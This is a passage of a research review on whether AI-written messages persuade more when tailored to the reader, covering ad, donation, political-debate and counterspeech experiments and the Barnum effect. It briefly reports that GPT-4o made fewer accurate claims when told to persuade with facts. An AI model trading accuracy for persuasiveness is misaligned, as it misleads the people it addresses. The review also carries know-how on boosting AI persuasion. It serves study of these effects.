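The main experiment tested whether tailored text gets a better response. Three AI models wrote several hundred ads, and the researchers chose the best for one article, relying mostly on GPT-4o's ratings of persuasiveness. They then ran a separate test for each of four groups, with five versions of the ad:

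- **Picture only**, with no text.
- **Generic** text, written to appeal to everyone.
- **Tone**, which adapted the language to the group and could name the group outright.
- **Themes**, which added ideas associated with the group, such as nostalgia for older readers.
- **Details**, which stressed parts of the article that might interest the group.

The table shows the percentage of people reached who liked, shared, saved, commented on or otherwise interacted with each ad. Each version reached about 480 to 820 people.

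| Group | Picture only | Generic | Tone | Themes | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55+ | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

El Fraihi and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from any kind of tailoring, but their statistical model compares each version with the picture alone. Compared with the generic text, the tone version did 6 percentage points better among both women and young adults, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 11 points in each case. The picture alone did almost as well as the tone version, so the difference may have arisen because the generic text put some of these people off, rather than because tailoring helped.

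Only 14% of over-55s engaged with the tone version, compared with 19% for the generic text, and in the model, this kind of tailoring also had a significant negative effect on older adults. People may dislike an ad that addresses them as old. But the test relied on Meta's own tool, so the algorithm may also have shown that version to less responsive people. The researchers acknowledge this and say their results show how tailored ads perform in practice, not how tailoring affects a given reader.

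They also asked 800 people from the same four groups to choose between the four versions with text. Men, women and young adults most often preferred the generic one, even though it did no better than the others on the platform. Over-55s thought people like them would prefer the tone version, which was the one that failed. Asking people which ad appeals to them, as most research on AI persuasion does, was a poor guide to how people responded on the platform.

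Advertisers may keep tailoring anyway, because lower costs matter more to a marketing department than whether the text or the algorithm caused them. In every group, at least one tailored version cost 1 to 3 euro cents less per interaction than the generic one.

The ads were tailored only to gender or age, which are poor predictors of what a person wants from a holiday. They promoted a single article, and nobody had to buy anything. A null result here does not rule out larger effects from tailoring based on better information about each person.

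### Can AI write for a personality?

Personality is one kind of information that ads might be tailored to. Software could already estimate people's traits from their online behaviour, but somebody still had to write an ad for each type. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) saw AI as a way to automate that writing. They gave OpenAI's models prompts as short as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and showed the results to 1,788 people over four sets of studies.

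In 33 tests of whether people responded better to messages that suited them, the effect was in the expected direction in 30 and statistically significant in 20. Matching messages to openness or extraversion gave the most consistent results, while matching ads to agreeableness had no effect. Telling people that an AI had written the ads for different personalities made no detectable difference.

Most of these tests compared messages for opposite types, such as an ad for extraverts and one for introverts. Extraverts may prefer the first because they like it or because the second bores them. Only the last study included a generic ad. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personality they had already measured and had ChatGPT write ads for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike sneakers to suit each person's most pronounced trait. For example, extraverts read about nightlife until sunrise,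 and people low in conscientiousness read that they could sleep in and forget about schedules.

People whose first Rome ad was tailored to them were willing to spend $117 more on the trip than people whose first Rome ad was generic. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a few dollars to nearly $230. For the sneakers, the difference was about $5 and not statistically significant. Tailoring may have mattered more for the trip because a weekend in Rome can suit different tastes more easily than a pair of sneakers can. Matz and colleagues also suggest that people may respond more to tailored ads when a purchase is expensive, because they care more about choosing well.

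Across the studies, matching had more effect on how persuasive people found a message than on what they said they would pay. In one experiment where each person saw only one version of each message, matching raised persuasiveness ratings but had no clear effect on willingness to pay. Nobody in the studies bought a phone or booked a trip, so they cannot confirm the increase in purchases reported from Facebook in 2017.

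Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, also relied on ratings. They had GPT-3.5 write one-line ads for an invented phone, aimed at people high in openness or in neuroticism (a tendency to worry), and compared them with human-written ads for the same traits. Each of 400 participants rated one ad. After seeing the AI's openness ad, people high in openness rated their likelihood of buying the phone at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for everyone else. The AI's neuroticism ad had the opposite result, with ratings of 3.77 from people high in neuroticism and 4.15 from everyone else, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

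That comparison is between different people reading the same ad. People high in openness may like any ad for a new gadget, and there was no generic ad to test this. When participants saw all four ads side by side, the two openness ads took 58% of the votes, which suggests that they were partly just better ads. The AI's ads took 51% of the votes and the human ones took 49%.

In a second study, Meguellati and colleagues stopped tailoring ads to personality. Humans and newer AI models made complete ads with pictures, using general tactics such as expert endorsement or popularity. This time, 59% of 800 participants preferred the AI's ad. The AI had no advantage when the tactic was scarcity (51.5%), but both ads in that comparison used scarcity, so it did not test whether scarcity works. The results show that AI can improve an ad without knowing anything about the reader, but they do not prove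 that general appeals beat tailored ones, because the two studies used different models and formats.

### Donation appeals for the wrong person

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared tailored donation appeals with generic and mismatched ones. In each of two online experiments, about 650 Americans read six short posts asking for donations to cancer research charities. Two posts were generic, two were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and two were tailored to the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man might see a post written for a young, secular, left-wing woman. A human wrote one post of each kind, and GPT-4.5 wrote the other. Participants did not know that any post was tailored, so a label such as "especially for you" could not have influenced them.

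Every participant had a bonus of 10 cents to keep or divide among the charities. In the second experiment, the average post received these shares of it:

- Tailored: 13.7%
- Generic: 11.1%
- Falsely tailored: 11.0%

Tailoring raised donations by about a quarter of a cent per post, or 23%. The difference is statistically significant, but the sums were tiny and the money came from the researchers. All six posts appeared on one page and competed for the same 10 cents. A tailored post may therefore have taken money from another charity rather than from the participant, so a fundraiser who sends a single appeal can't count on the same gain.

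In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. They received a larger share of the donated money than falsely tailored posts, by 3.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 7.3), but that could be because a bad fit reduced donations as much as because a good fit increased them.

Caffier and colleagues attribute the better result in the second experiment to the human writers. The first experiment used behavioural scientists and students, who wrote for all sorts of people, while the second used ordinary Americans, who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a $10 prize. But better human writers cannot explain why tailoring seemed to help the AI's posts in the second experiment at least as clearly as it helped the human posts, since the AI's posts were the same in both experiments. The two results may differ mostly by chance, in which case the true benefit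 of tailoring is probably between nothing and a quarter of a cent.

In the second experiment, participants rated the AI's tailored and generic posts as about equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7) and its falsely tailored posts as less persuasive (4.55). Donations followed a different pattern. Tailored posts raised more than generic ones, and falsely tailored posts raised no less, so neither measure was a reliable guide to the other.

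Whether a person or an AI wrote the post mattered about as much as whether it was tailored. In the second experiment, AI-written posts received 13.3% of the bonus on average, and human-written posts received 10.5%.

### When tailoring pays

Tailoring requires the sender to guess what the recipient is like, and it is worthwhile if the expected gain from correct guesses exceeds the expected loss from wrong ones. Judging by the donations in Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, wrong guesses did so little harm that even a sender who was usually wrong would benefit from tailoring. Judging by the ratings of the AI's posts, correct guesses brought no gain and wrong ones did some harm, so generic text would always be safer. Real mistakes are usually milder than getting all four attributes backwards, but a mistake about a specific fact can be worse, as with the phishing emails about nonexistent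 lesson plans. The researchers advise fundraisers with unreliable data to use generic appeals, which seems sensible when the possible gain is this small.

Tailoring also has the best record with actions that require little of the recipient, such as opening an email or becoming a sales lead. A small nudge can sway someone who is nearly indifferent, but it is unlikely to outweigh the price of a holiday. The Facebook experiments of 2017 are the main evidence that tailoring affects purchases, but they are also the most vulnerable to the problem with ad delivery.

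A field experiment on charitable giving is a partial exception. Munz, Jung and Alter (2020), in *Name Similarity Encourages Generosity*, worked with DonorsChoose, a website where people fund classroom projects, to email 30,297 potential donors on behalf of real teachers. Donors who shared the teacher's surname were more likely to open the email, click on the link and donate than those with a different name. They also gave more money overall, and unlike the 10-cent bonus, the money was their own.

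The design was also unusually good. According to a poster by Munz (2018), the researchers found two donors with the same surname as each teacher, then randomly assigned donors to keep their match or swap. The donors who swapped served as a mismatched control. Because the emails went directly to individuals, no algorithm chose who would see them.

In appeals for classroom donations, a shared surname worked better than a shared initial, gender, ethnicity or national origin of the surname, even though it was irrelevant to whether a classroom needed books. This is perhaps because people feel that their surname belongs to them and their family in a way that "female" or "aged 55+" does not. Similarly, in two American Red Cross field experiments, people were more likely to donate when reminded that they had given before or that they belonged to a local community. Advertisers can obtain a person's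 age bracket more easily than these details, but few people would donate because of their age bracket.

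## Are AI arguments more persuasive when the model knows whom it is addressing?

AI arguments are slightly more persuasive when the model has information about the person it is addressing. Arguments made without that information shift opinions by 8 or 9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and the best estimate is that having it adds about half a point. In a well-known experiment, GPT-4 with a few facts about its debate opponent had 81% higher odds of moving the opponent's opinion than a human did. That result seems to conflict with the half-point estimate mostly because it compares GPT-4 with a human, whereas the estimate compares AI arguments made with and without personal information.

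Nearly all of these experiments are about political opinions, and they measure persuasion rather than compliance.

### What the 81% figure compares

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use this information "astutely". Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

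The researchers compared each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal information:

| Opponent | Odds of higher agreement with the opponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | 81% higher | 26% to 161% higher |
| GPT-4 without it | 22% higher | 16% lower to 77% higher |
| Human with personal information | 16% lower | 42% lower to 23% higher |

The 81% figure therefore combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the personal information. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of the information. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives an odds ratio of about 1.49, so the information raised the odds by about 49%. Salvi and colleagues report a P-value of 0.04 for this comparison, which implies a 95% interval from about 2% to nearly 120%. Only 150 people debated each version, so the benefit could be large or almost nothing.

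The 81% figure is also an increase in odds, not in the number of people who changed their minds. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal information shifted opinions 0.36 points further on the five-point scale than a human without that information did. That is 9% of the scale's range, with an interval from 3% to 15%.

The debate format makes the result harder to apply elsewhere. People who argue for a position often talk themselves into it, and participants in every group except the one facing the informed GPT-4 tended to become more attached to the side they had defended. Part of the informed GPT-4's effect may have been to stop people from convincing themselves, which would matter less for a voter who is only reading a leaflet. It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the information. Its style, measured by the kinds of words it used, was much the same either way, although such counts could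 miss a change in which argument it chose.

### Larger experiments found little or no benefit

Four other teams compared personalized and non-personalized AI arguments directly, in larger experiments. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote messages on four political issues while participants waited. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment on immigration and another on whether American teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for candidates before several elections, and the researchers tested personalization before the 2025 Polish presidential election. In the largest study, *The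 Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 AI models discussed 707 issues with people in the United Kingdom.

| Study | Participants | What the personalized version knew | Extra shift from personalization, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | Demographic and political details | −1.4 (about −3.6 to 0.9) |
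| Argyle and colleagues | 3,681 in two experiments | Demographics, party, ideology and views on the issue | No clear difference; the design could detect about 1.5 or more |
| Lin and colleagues (Poland) | 2,118 | Preferred candidate, likelihood of voting, most important issue and reasons | 1.6 (−2.9 to 6.0), in the gap between rival chatbots |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes with demographics | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |

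In the 2024 experiment, messages written for the individual shifted opinions by 4.8 points, compared with 6.2 for messages written for everyone. The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.23). In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) later stressed that they had not shown AI personalization to be ineffective. They had tested only one model with one style of prompt, and regarded their result as a possible lower bound.

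Argyle and colleagues gave every participant an argument against that person's existing view. Generic and personalized messages each moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, compared with people who read or chatted about board games. The researchers told GPT-4 not to mention the reader's characteristics openly, so the experiment tested tailored content without any claim that it was tailored.

The researchers also asked another model to summarize the main argument of each message in a sentence. The summaries of the generic and personalized messages overlapped almost completely, so GPT-4 had changed the presentation but little of the argument. This may be why personalization made so little difference, and it suggests that a model given a profile won't necessarily tailor its message much.

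In Poland, Lin and colleagues compared people who had talked to a chatbot supporting Rafał Trzaskowski with people who had talked to one supporting his rival, Karol Nawrocki. On a 100-point scale of preference between the two candidates, the gap between the groups was 9.9 points with personalization (95% interval 6.7 to 13.2) and about 8.4 points without it. Because the gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, the 1.6-point difference amounts to about 0.8 points per conversation. In another version, preventing the chatbots from using facts shrank the gap by 7.7 points.

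The turnout results from Poland are weak evidence that knowing the voter helps. Trzaskowski supporters who talked to the personalized pro-Trzaskowski chatbot rated their likelihood of voting 4.4 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Nawrocki chatbot. This advantage disappeared in the non-personalized version, but it disappeared just as completely in a version with shorter instructions that kept all the personal information. Among Nawrocki's supporters, the estimated effect of removing personalization was in the opposite direction.

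### Half a point is hard to detect

These results are more consistent than they look, because a true benefit from personalization of about 0.4 points fits within the intervals from both the 2024 experiment and the Polish one, and Argyle and colleagues could not have detected a benefit of that size.

An experiment needs roughly 22,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.43 points. This estimate assumes that people's final opinions had a standard deviation of about 16 points after adjusting for their initial opinions, as the standard errors reported by Hackenburg and colleagues imply.

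With 150 people in each group, as in the debates with GPT-4, and similar variation, the difference would have to be about 5 points to have the same chance of being detected. If the true benefit is much smaller, a small experiment will usually miss it. When such an experiment does find a significant effect, the estimate will be too high, because only an overestimate could have been significant. This is a good reason to suspect that the 49% increase in odds is too high, although personal information might really help more in a debate.

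### How a profile compares with other improvements

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested several other ways of making AI more persuasive, so the effect of personalization can be compared with theirs. None of the three personalization methods they tried raised the average shift in opinion by more than a point. The simplest was to put the person's initial opinion, and a written explanation of it, into the model's instructions. They also trained models on conversations that included this information along with nine demographic and political details, and built a separate "reward model" that used the same information to predict which reply would persuade that person best.

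The table compares the combined effect of personalization with the effects of other changes. The last column gives the average shift in opinion without the change.

| Change | Extra shift (95% interval) | Shift without it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) | 8.5 |
| Asking the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | 8.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) | 7.3 |
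| Choosing replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.63 (0.21 to 1.05) | 9.8 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 (2.91 to 4.09) | about 9 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 (P < 0.001) | 6.9 |

A campaign could gain about five times as much persuasion by asking the model for facts and evidence as by giving it information about each voter, and would need no personal data. Switching to the newer of the two versions of GPT-4o would have increased persuasion eight times as much as the personal information did. The two versions were probably about the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them came mostly from how OpenAI trained the newer one after its initial training.

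Reward models increased persuasiveness much more for open models, whose weights anyone can download, than for commercial ones. For commercial models, the gain was 0.63 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from the gain from personalization. Technical improvements therefore do not always have a clearly larger effect than personalization.

The most persuasive conversations tended to contain the most factual claims. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with an extra shift of about 0.3 points, so personal information was worth about as much as one or two more claims. This comparison is rough because prompts that produced more claims also differed in other ways. More claims did not mean more accurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

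A half-point gain may still matter to someone who can reach millions of people cheaply. But an average shift does not show how many people would vote differently.

### Why does the profile add so little?

A good generic argument might leave little room for improvement. In a University of Oxford (2024) statement about the 2024 experiment, Margetts emphasized the persuasiveness of GPT-4's best untargeted message. But the generic arguments in the later study were well short of a limit, since better prompts and training added several points. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most effective techniques, they estimated a shift of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across everything they tested.

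The results do not suggest that weaker models gained more from personalization, as they also should have if strong generic arguments reduced its benefit. The estimated gains were 0.06 and 0.25 points in two tests of open models without extra persuasion training, and −0.20, −0.06, 0.62 and 0.77 points in four similar tests of commercial models. These estimates are too uncertain to show that stronger models use personal information better.

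Another possibility is that a profile is a poor guide to which argument will work. Suppose a city has two arguments for a new tram line, one about jobs and one about clean air. For half the residents, the jobs argument shifts opinions by 10 points and the clean-air argument by 6. For the other half, the effects are reversed.

- Sending everyone the same argument produces an average shift of 8 points.
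- Sending everyone the right argument produces 10 points.
- Guessing each person's preferred argument correctly 60% of the time produces 8.4 points.

In this example, poor guesses reduce the benefit of personalization from 2 points to 0.4, even though people respond quite differently from one another. AI models may well guess poorly. Hackenburg and Margetts cite an evaluation of nine models in which none accurately reproduced the political opinions of 22 American demographic groups. A model that can't predict a group's opinions is unlikely to predict which argument will persuade that group.

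But a small benefit could also mean that people respond to the same arguments in much the same way. If the better argument shifted each resident by 8.5 points and the worse one by 7.5, even perfect guesses would add only half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their result as evidence for theories in which people's responses differ only slightly.

The kind of information they used supports this interpretation. Their models had each person's opinion and the reasons for it in the person's own words, which should be a much better guide than age or gender. If poor information were the main problem, this should have produced a bigger gain than the earlier experiments with demographics. The models may still have used the information poorly, and newer models might do better. But how much people differ in their responses to the arguments limits what any model can gain from choosing between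 them.

Personality may be a better basis for choosing arguments than demographics. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political ads tailored to personality were more effective than ads that were not. This fits the experiments on consumer ads by Matz and colleagues, but in both cases people may prefer a matching message without lastingly changing their opinions.

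Length may also matter. A model with enough space can mention both jobs and clean air, so it doesn't need to know which the reader cares about. In the debates, GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which would have forced it to choose. Personal information might therefore be more useful for a short message than for a long conversation. None of these studies varied length and personal information separately, so this is only a guess, but it would be easy to test.

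### A profile or a conversation?

A model can also get information about someone during a conversation. Suppose Ines, the nurse from the earlier examples, asks the adult education centre's chatbot about pottery. If the centre has given the chatbot her form, it could recommend the Saturday class straight away. This is a *supplied profile*. Without the form, it might recommend Tuesday evenings first, then Saturdays once Ines says she works on Tuesday evenings. This is *adaptation during conversation*, and by its second message the chatbot has the same information about her schedule as the form would have given it.

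In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues call non-personalized, the model could still read and respond to what the person wrote. The 0.43-point estimate is therefore the benefit of adding a profile to a conversation, not of personalization as a whole. A profile could be quite valuable on its own and still add little once people start explaining their views.

However, adaptation cannot explain all of the small effects. Participants in the 2024 experiment and in two of the groups that Argyle and colleagues compared read a single message. The generic messages could not be adapted to readers' replies, yet the personalized ones did no better. In the debates, both versions of GPT-4 could respond to what their opponents wrote, and the profile still seemed to help.

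It is also uncertain how much adapting to a person's replies adds to a model's persuasiveness. In the UK study, conversations shifted opinions more than a single message did, by about 3 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while the single message was 200 words long. People may have been more persuaded because they saw more arguments or paid closer attention, even if the model's responses to them made no difference.

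Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage for their six-turn conversations. Their conversational model also had the participant's profile, so they did not test a conversation without one. Their conversation therefore differed from their generic message in both profile and format, and even the two changes together produced no clear gain. The researchers suggest that longer conversations might have different results.

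The Polish experiment comes closest to removing both kinds of personalization. The non-personalized chatbot had no profile of the person and was told not to adjust its tone or content to their reactions. It could briefly acknowledge each message before returning to general arguments for its candidate. This reduced the gap between the rival chatbots from 9.9 to about 8.4 points, but the interval around that change includes both a loss of more than half the effect and a modest gain. Only the personalized chatbot was encouraged to use analogies and answer objections. The experiment therefore cannot show how much adaptation matters, but it does show that a chatbot can persuade people while mostly ignoring what they say.

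Some strategies that pay close attention to the person did worse than simpler ones. Argyle and colleagues tested motivational interviewing, in which the model asks questions to help people find their own reasons for changing their minds. It was often the least effective of their four approaches, although they had expected it to be the most effective. It had no significant effect on opinions about immigration.

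Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that two persuasion techniques worked less well than having the model simply try to be as persuasive as possible. Opinions shifted 1.5 points less when the model used deep canvassing, which involves asking about people's experiences and listening without judgement, and 0.8 points less when it used moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds.

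These strategies may have left less room for evidence. In the most recent of the three UK experiments, conversations that used deep canvassing contained about 2 factual claims on average, compared with about 22 when the model was instructed to use facts. When AI models talked to strangers about politics, giving people new information was more effective than spending the conversation on the views they already held. This doesn't show that listening is useless, since a human canvasser who listens may build a relationship that a chatbot cannot.

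### Replies to abusive posts

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) compares giving a model information about a conversation with giving it information about a person. Counterspeech means replies that challenge abusive posts or try to calm the discussion. The study used Llama 2, a small open model, to reply to 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. The generic version received only the toxic comment. Another version also received up to two earlier messages in the conversation, and a third received those messages plus ten of the user's previous comments.

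The researchers had crowdworkers rate the replies instead of posting them. The raters judged, among other things, how likely each reply was to persuade the user who wrote the toxic comment to be more civil. One group of 2,444 raters saw only the comment and the reply, and another group of 2,353 also saw the earlier conversation and a summary of the user's past comments.

When raters did not see the user's history, they found replies based on both the conversation and that history significantly more persuasive than generic ones. When they saw it, only replies based on the conversation alone were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. The user's history therefore had no consistent benefit beyond that of the conversation. Replies that used the history were also about a third longer than generic replies, which could have made them seem more thoughtful.

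Four other versions did worse than the generic one. Cima and colleagues had trained these further on examples of counterspeech, ordinary Reddit discussions or both, and some also used the conversation or the user's history. A comparison points to the extra training as the cause, rather than too much personalization. One of the four had the same information as the successful version that used the conversation and history. Every reply from the successful version contained an appeal for better behaviour or another sign of moderation, but about 91% of replies from the version with extra training contained neither. The extra training had taught the model to write short remarks that resembled ordinary comments.

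Like many advertising experiments, the study is weakened by its reliance on raters predicting how someone else would react. People who post abuse may respond very differently from paid volunteers. Cima and colleagues mention a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which AI replies adapted to hateful posts increased toxicity, while a generic warning reduced the number of later hateful posts. A reply to the details of a hateful post may encourage its author to keep arguing because it gives them more to argue with than a standard warning does.

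## Does believing that a message was made for you matter more than the tailoring itself?

Calling something personal can make it seem more accurate or more effective, even when everybody gets the same thing. There is much less evidence that this label makes people buy, donate or change their minds, and it puts some buyers off. Researchers have rarely varied the tailoring separately from the belief that a message is tailored, so nobody can yet say which matters more.

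The experiments on ads, donation appeals and political arguments mostly compared tailored messages with untailored ones. This is the right comparison for a sender deciding whether tailoring is worth the effort, but it can mislead anyone who wants to know why tailoring works, because readers may miss real tailoring or imagine tailoring that isn't there.

### Tailoring that readers miss or imagine

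In *Web Personalisation is more complicated than you thought* (2015), Jones describes three experiments from which University of Miami researchers concluded that a message works better when the recipient perceives it as personalized, whether or not it is. In one, people addressed by their real name were as interested in the product as people addressed as "Dear Consumer". In another, people lost interest when the researchers used the wrong name, such as calling a David "Kevin". In the last, the researchers found out where participants liked to go on holiday and showed them an ad for that kind of destination. Participants were equally interested whether or not the ad named their favourite place.

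If they are right, comparing tailored messages with generic ones could badly understate the effect of the belief. Suppose that people who think the adult education centre wrote an email for them click 10% of the time, and everyone else clicks 4% of the time. If 60% of those who get the tailored email and 40% of those who get the generic one hold that belief, the click rates will be 7.6% and 6.4%. Tailoring seems to add only 1.2 percentage points, although the belief adds 6.

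But simply comparing believers with everyone else could be just as misleading. If Ines is already looking for a pottery class, she is likely both to click on the email and to feel that it suits her. Believers would then click more often than other people even if the belief had no effect.

Both holiday ads in the Miami experiments showed a kind of destination the person liked, so the result suggests that an ad that fits the reader doesn't need a label. It doesn't show that belief can replace fit. Jones gives no sample sizes, and a small experiment would easily miss the benefit of using someone's name. It would take about 4,600 people per group to reliably detect the increase in opening rates that names produced in the test-preparation company's emails.

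The wrong name had the clearest effect, perhaps because it made readers think the message was meant for someone else. Caffier and colleagues give the same explanation for the weaker response to some falsely tailored donation appeals.

*It Is All in the Name* (2016) examines how this belief might work by comparing the use of the recipient's name, a familiar context and an open claim of tailoring. Perceived personalization statistically accounted for the personalized ads' effects on attention, thoughts and attitudes towards the message. People who saw an ad as personal paid more attention to it, which led to both more favourable and more critical thoughts.

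That could explain why personalization helps some messages and not others. *Is Personalized Communication Superior?* (2011) describes an earlier experiment in which 124 people received either a generic or a personalized newsletter. The personalized one was no more persuasive overall, but its effect depended on how much people enjoyed thinking and how concerned they were about privacy.

Some kinds of tailoring are also easier to notice than others. *Let's get personal* (De Keyzer, Dens and De Pelsmacker, 2022) found that social media ads seemed most personal when they used someone's interests, location or age. Gender, life events and referrals from friends had less effect, so an ad tailored only by gender may seem like an ordinary ad to many women.

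Tailoring to personality may be even harder to notice in a single message. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) found no association between tailoring an individual AI-written message to the recipient's personality and how the recipient rated it. However, people who received a larger share of tailored messages were more likely to describe the messages as personalized. An experiment that shows each person only one message could miss an impression that builds up over time.

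### Horoscopes and the Barnum effect

The best evidence that a claim of tailoring can work without any actual tailoring comes from personality readings. For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer gave 39 psychology students a personality test. A week later, he handed each of them a typed description with their name on it. All the descriptions contained the same 13 statements, mostly from an astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

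The students then rated the description and the test from 0 to 5. Thirty-four gave the description a 4 or 5, and 38 rated the test that highly. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. One student accepted only five statements and gave the description a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Psychologists call this willingness to accept general descriptions as personal ones the *Barnum effect*, after the showman P. T. Barnum, who tried to offer something for everybody.

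Forer told all the students that their description was personal, so his demonstration cannot show how much that claim contributed to their acceptance of it. They may have accepted the statements simply because the statements were true, a point Dickson and Kelly (1985) make in their review of the research, *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*. Most people criticize themselves at times, for example, and those who agree that they do are not being gullible.

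The psychologist C. R. Snyder and his colleagues tested the effect of telling people that a message was made for them. In 1972, Snyder and Larson gave people a general description and told some of them that it was specifically for them and others that it was generally true of people. Those who thought it was for them rated it more accurate. Dickson and Kelly list several experiments that found the same thing and two that found no significant difference.

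In a 1974 experiment described in SciTechDaily's *The Barnum Effect* (2022), student "astrologers" asked people for different amounts of information, then gave everyone the same horoscope.

| Information the person gave | Average accuracy rating |
|---|---|
| None | 3.24 |
| Month of birth | 3.76 |
| Exact date of birth | 4.38 |

The horoscope seemed more accurate to people who had supplied more information, although the astrologers did not use it. The claimed method seems to matter less. *Acceptance of general personality interpretations* (Snyder, Larsen and Bloom, 1976) found that people accepted a description equally readily whether they were told it came from psychology, handwriting analysis or astrology.

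People may not be as easily fooled as these ratings suggest. In a 1977 study by Greene, students considered a general description accurate but said it did not fit them as unique individuals. In a later experiment by Harris and Greene, students rated general descriptions as more accurate than their real personality test results, but less individual. A researcher who asks only "How well does this describe you?" will therefore learn little about whether readers think somebody wrote the description for them.

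### Predictions and treatments that only seem personal

Researchers were testing computerized versions of the Barnum effect in the 1970s. Telling people that a computer had produced their personality description made no clear difference. In one experiment, descriptions credited to a computer got the same average rating as those credited to a psychologist, 3.48.

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, ran a modern version of this experiment with 238 people. Participants answered questions for fake astrological and personality assessments, then played an investment game. They received made-up predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. Half got positive predictions and the rest got negative ones.

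People found the predictions fairly convincing. The researchers estimated that a typical participant in their reference group, women with a bachelor's degree, would rate the validity of a positive AI prediction at 5.10 out of 7. Astrological predictions scored 0.66 points lower, and predictions from personality psychology scored about the same as the AI ones. Participants rated the AI predictions 0.23 points higher for personalization than for validity. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones, and more analytical thinkers were not clearly less likely to believe them.

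Lee and colleagues, like Forer, did not tell any participants that the predictions were generic. Their experiment shows that people will accept fictitious AI predictions as personal, but it does not show how much less they would have believed the same text if they had not been told it was personal.

*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that negative predictions scored 1.19 points lower on validity than positive ones, and that positive predictions also seemed more personalized. Since none of the predictions was real, this suggests that liking a message can make it feel personal. The analysis in *It Is All in the Name* assumes instead that feeling an ad is personal makes people like it. If the influence runs in both directions, such an analysis will overestimate the effect of believing that an ad is personal.

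A medical experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who is told that a treatment is personalised. Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023), in *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, applied painful heat to the forearms of 85 people, who used a fake pain-relief machine during half of the trials. Everyone gave a saliva sample and took a fake skin test. The researchers told one group that they were adjusting the machine to the results, and told the other that the tests only checked eligibility. Both groups used the same machine, heard explanations of similar length and then rated their pain with an assistant who did not know which group they were in.

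| Group | Fall in pain intensity (0–100 scale) | Fall in unpleasantness |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the machine was personalized | 5.8 points (11%) | 7.3 points (16%) |
| Told that the machine was generally effective | 1.4 points (3%) | 1.4 points (3%) |

Neither group received any real tailoring, so the difference between them must come from the claim of tailoring and the performance that supported it. That performance included a DNA kit, a medical building and an experimenter turning dials, so it was far more elaborate than the words "chosen for you" in an email. The benefit was modest, at about 4 points on a 100-point scale of pain intensity.

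People can also believe that a system is helping them when their performance has not changed. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), participants solved word puzzles after hearing either that AI would use their webcam to adapt the difficulty to them or that they would get no support. Those who expected the adaptation rated their own performance more highly, but there was no significant difference in the number of errors. Because participants were promised both AI and adaptation, either could have raised their expectations.

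All of these experiments measured what people felt or judged. That is the outcome that matters for pain, but a seller or a fraudster wants people to act.

### When "for you" makes people suspicious

In *Beating the Market* (2013), Sela, Simonson and Kivetz report six experiments suggesting that people may value an offer less when the seller says it suits their preferences than when it seems to suit them by accident. In one experiment, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people who had said they were very interested in financial and world news could choose between $5 in cash and a discounted subscription to *The Economist*. The researchers told half of them that the offer was "designed especially for the classic reader of The Economist" and the other half that it was meant to get the average person excited about the magazine.

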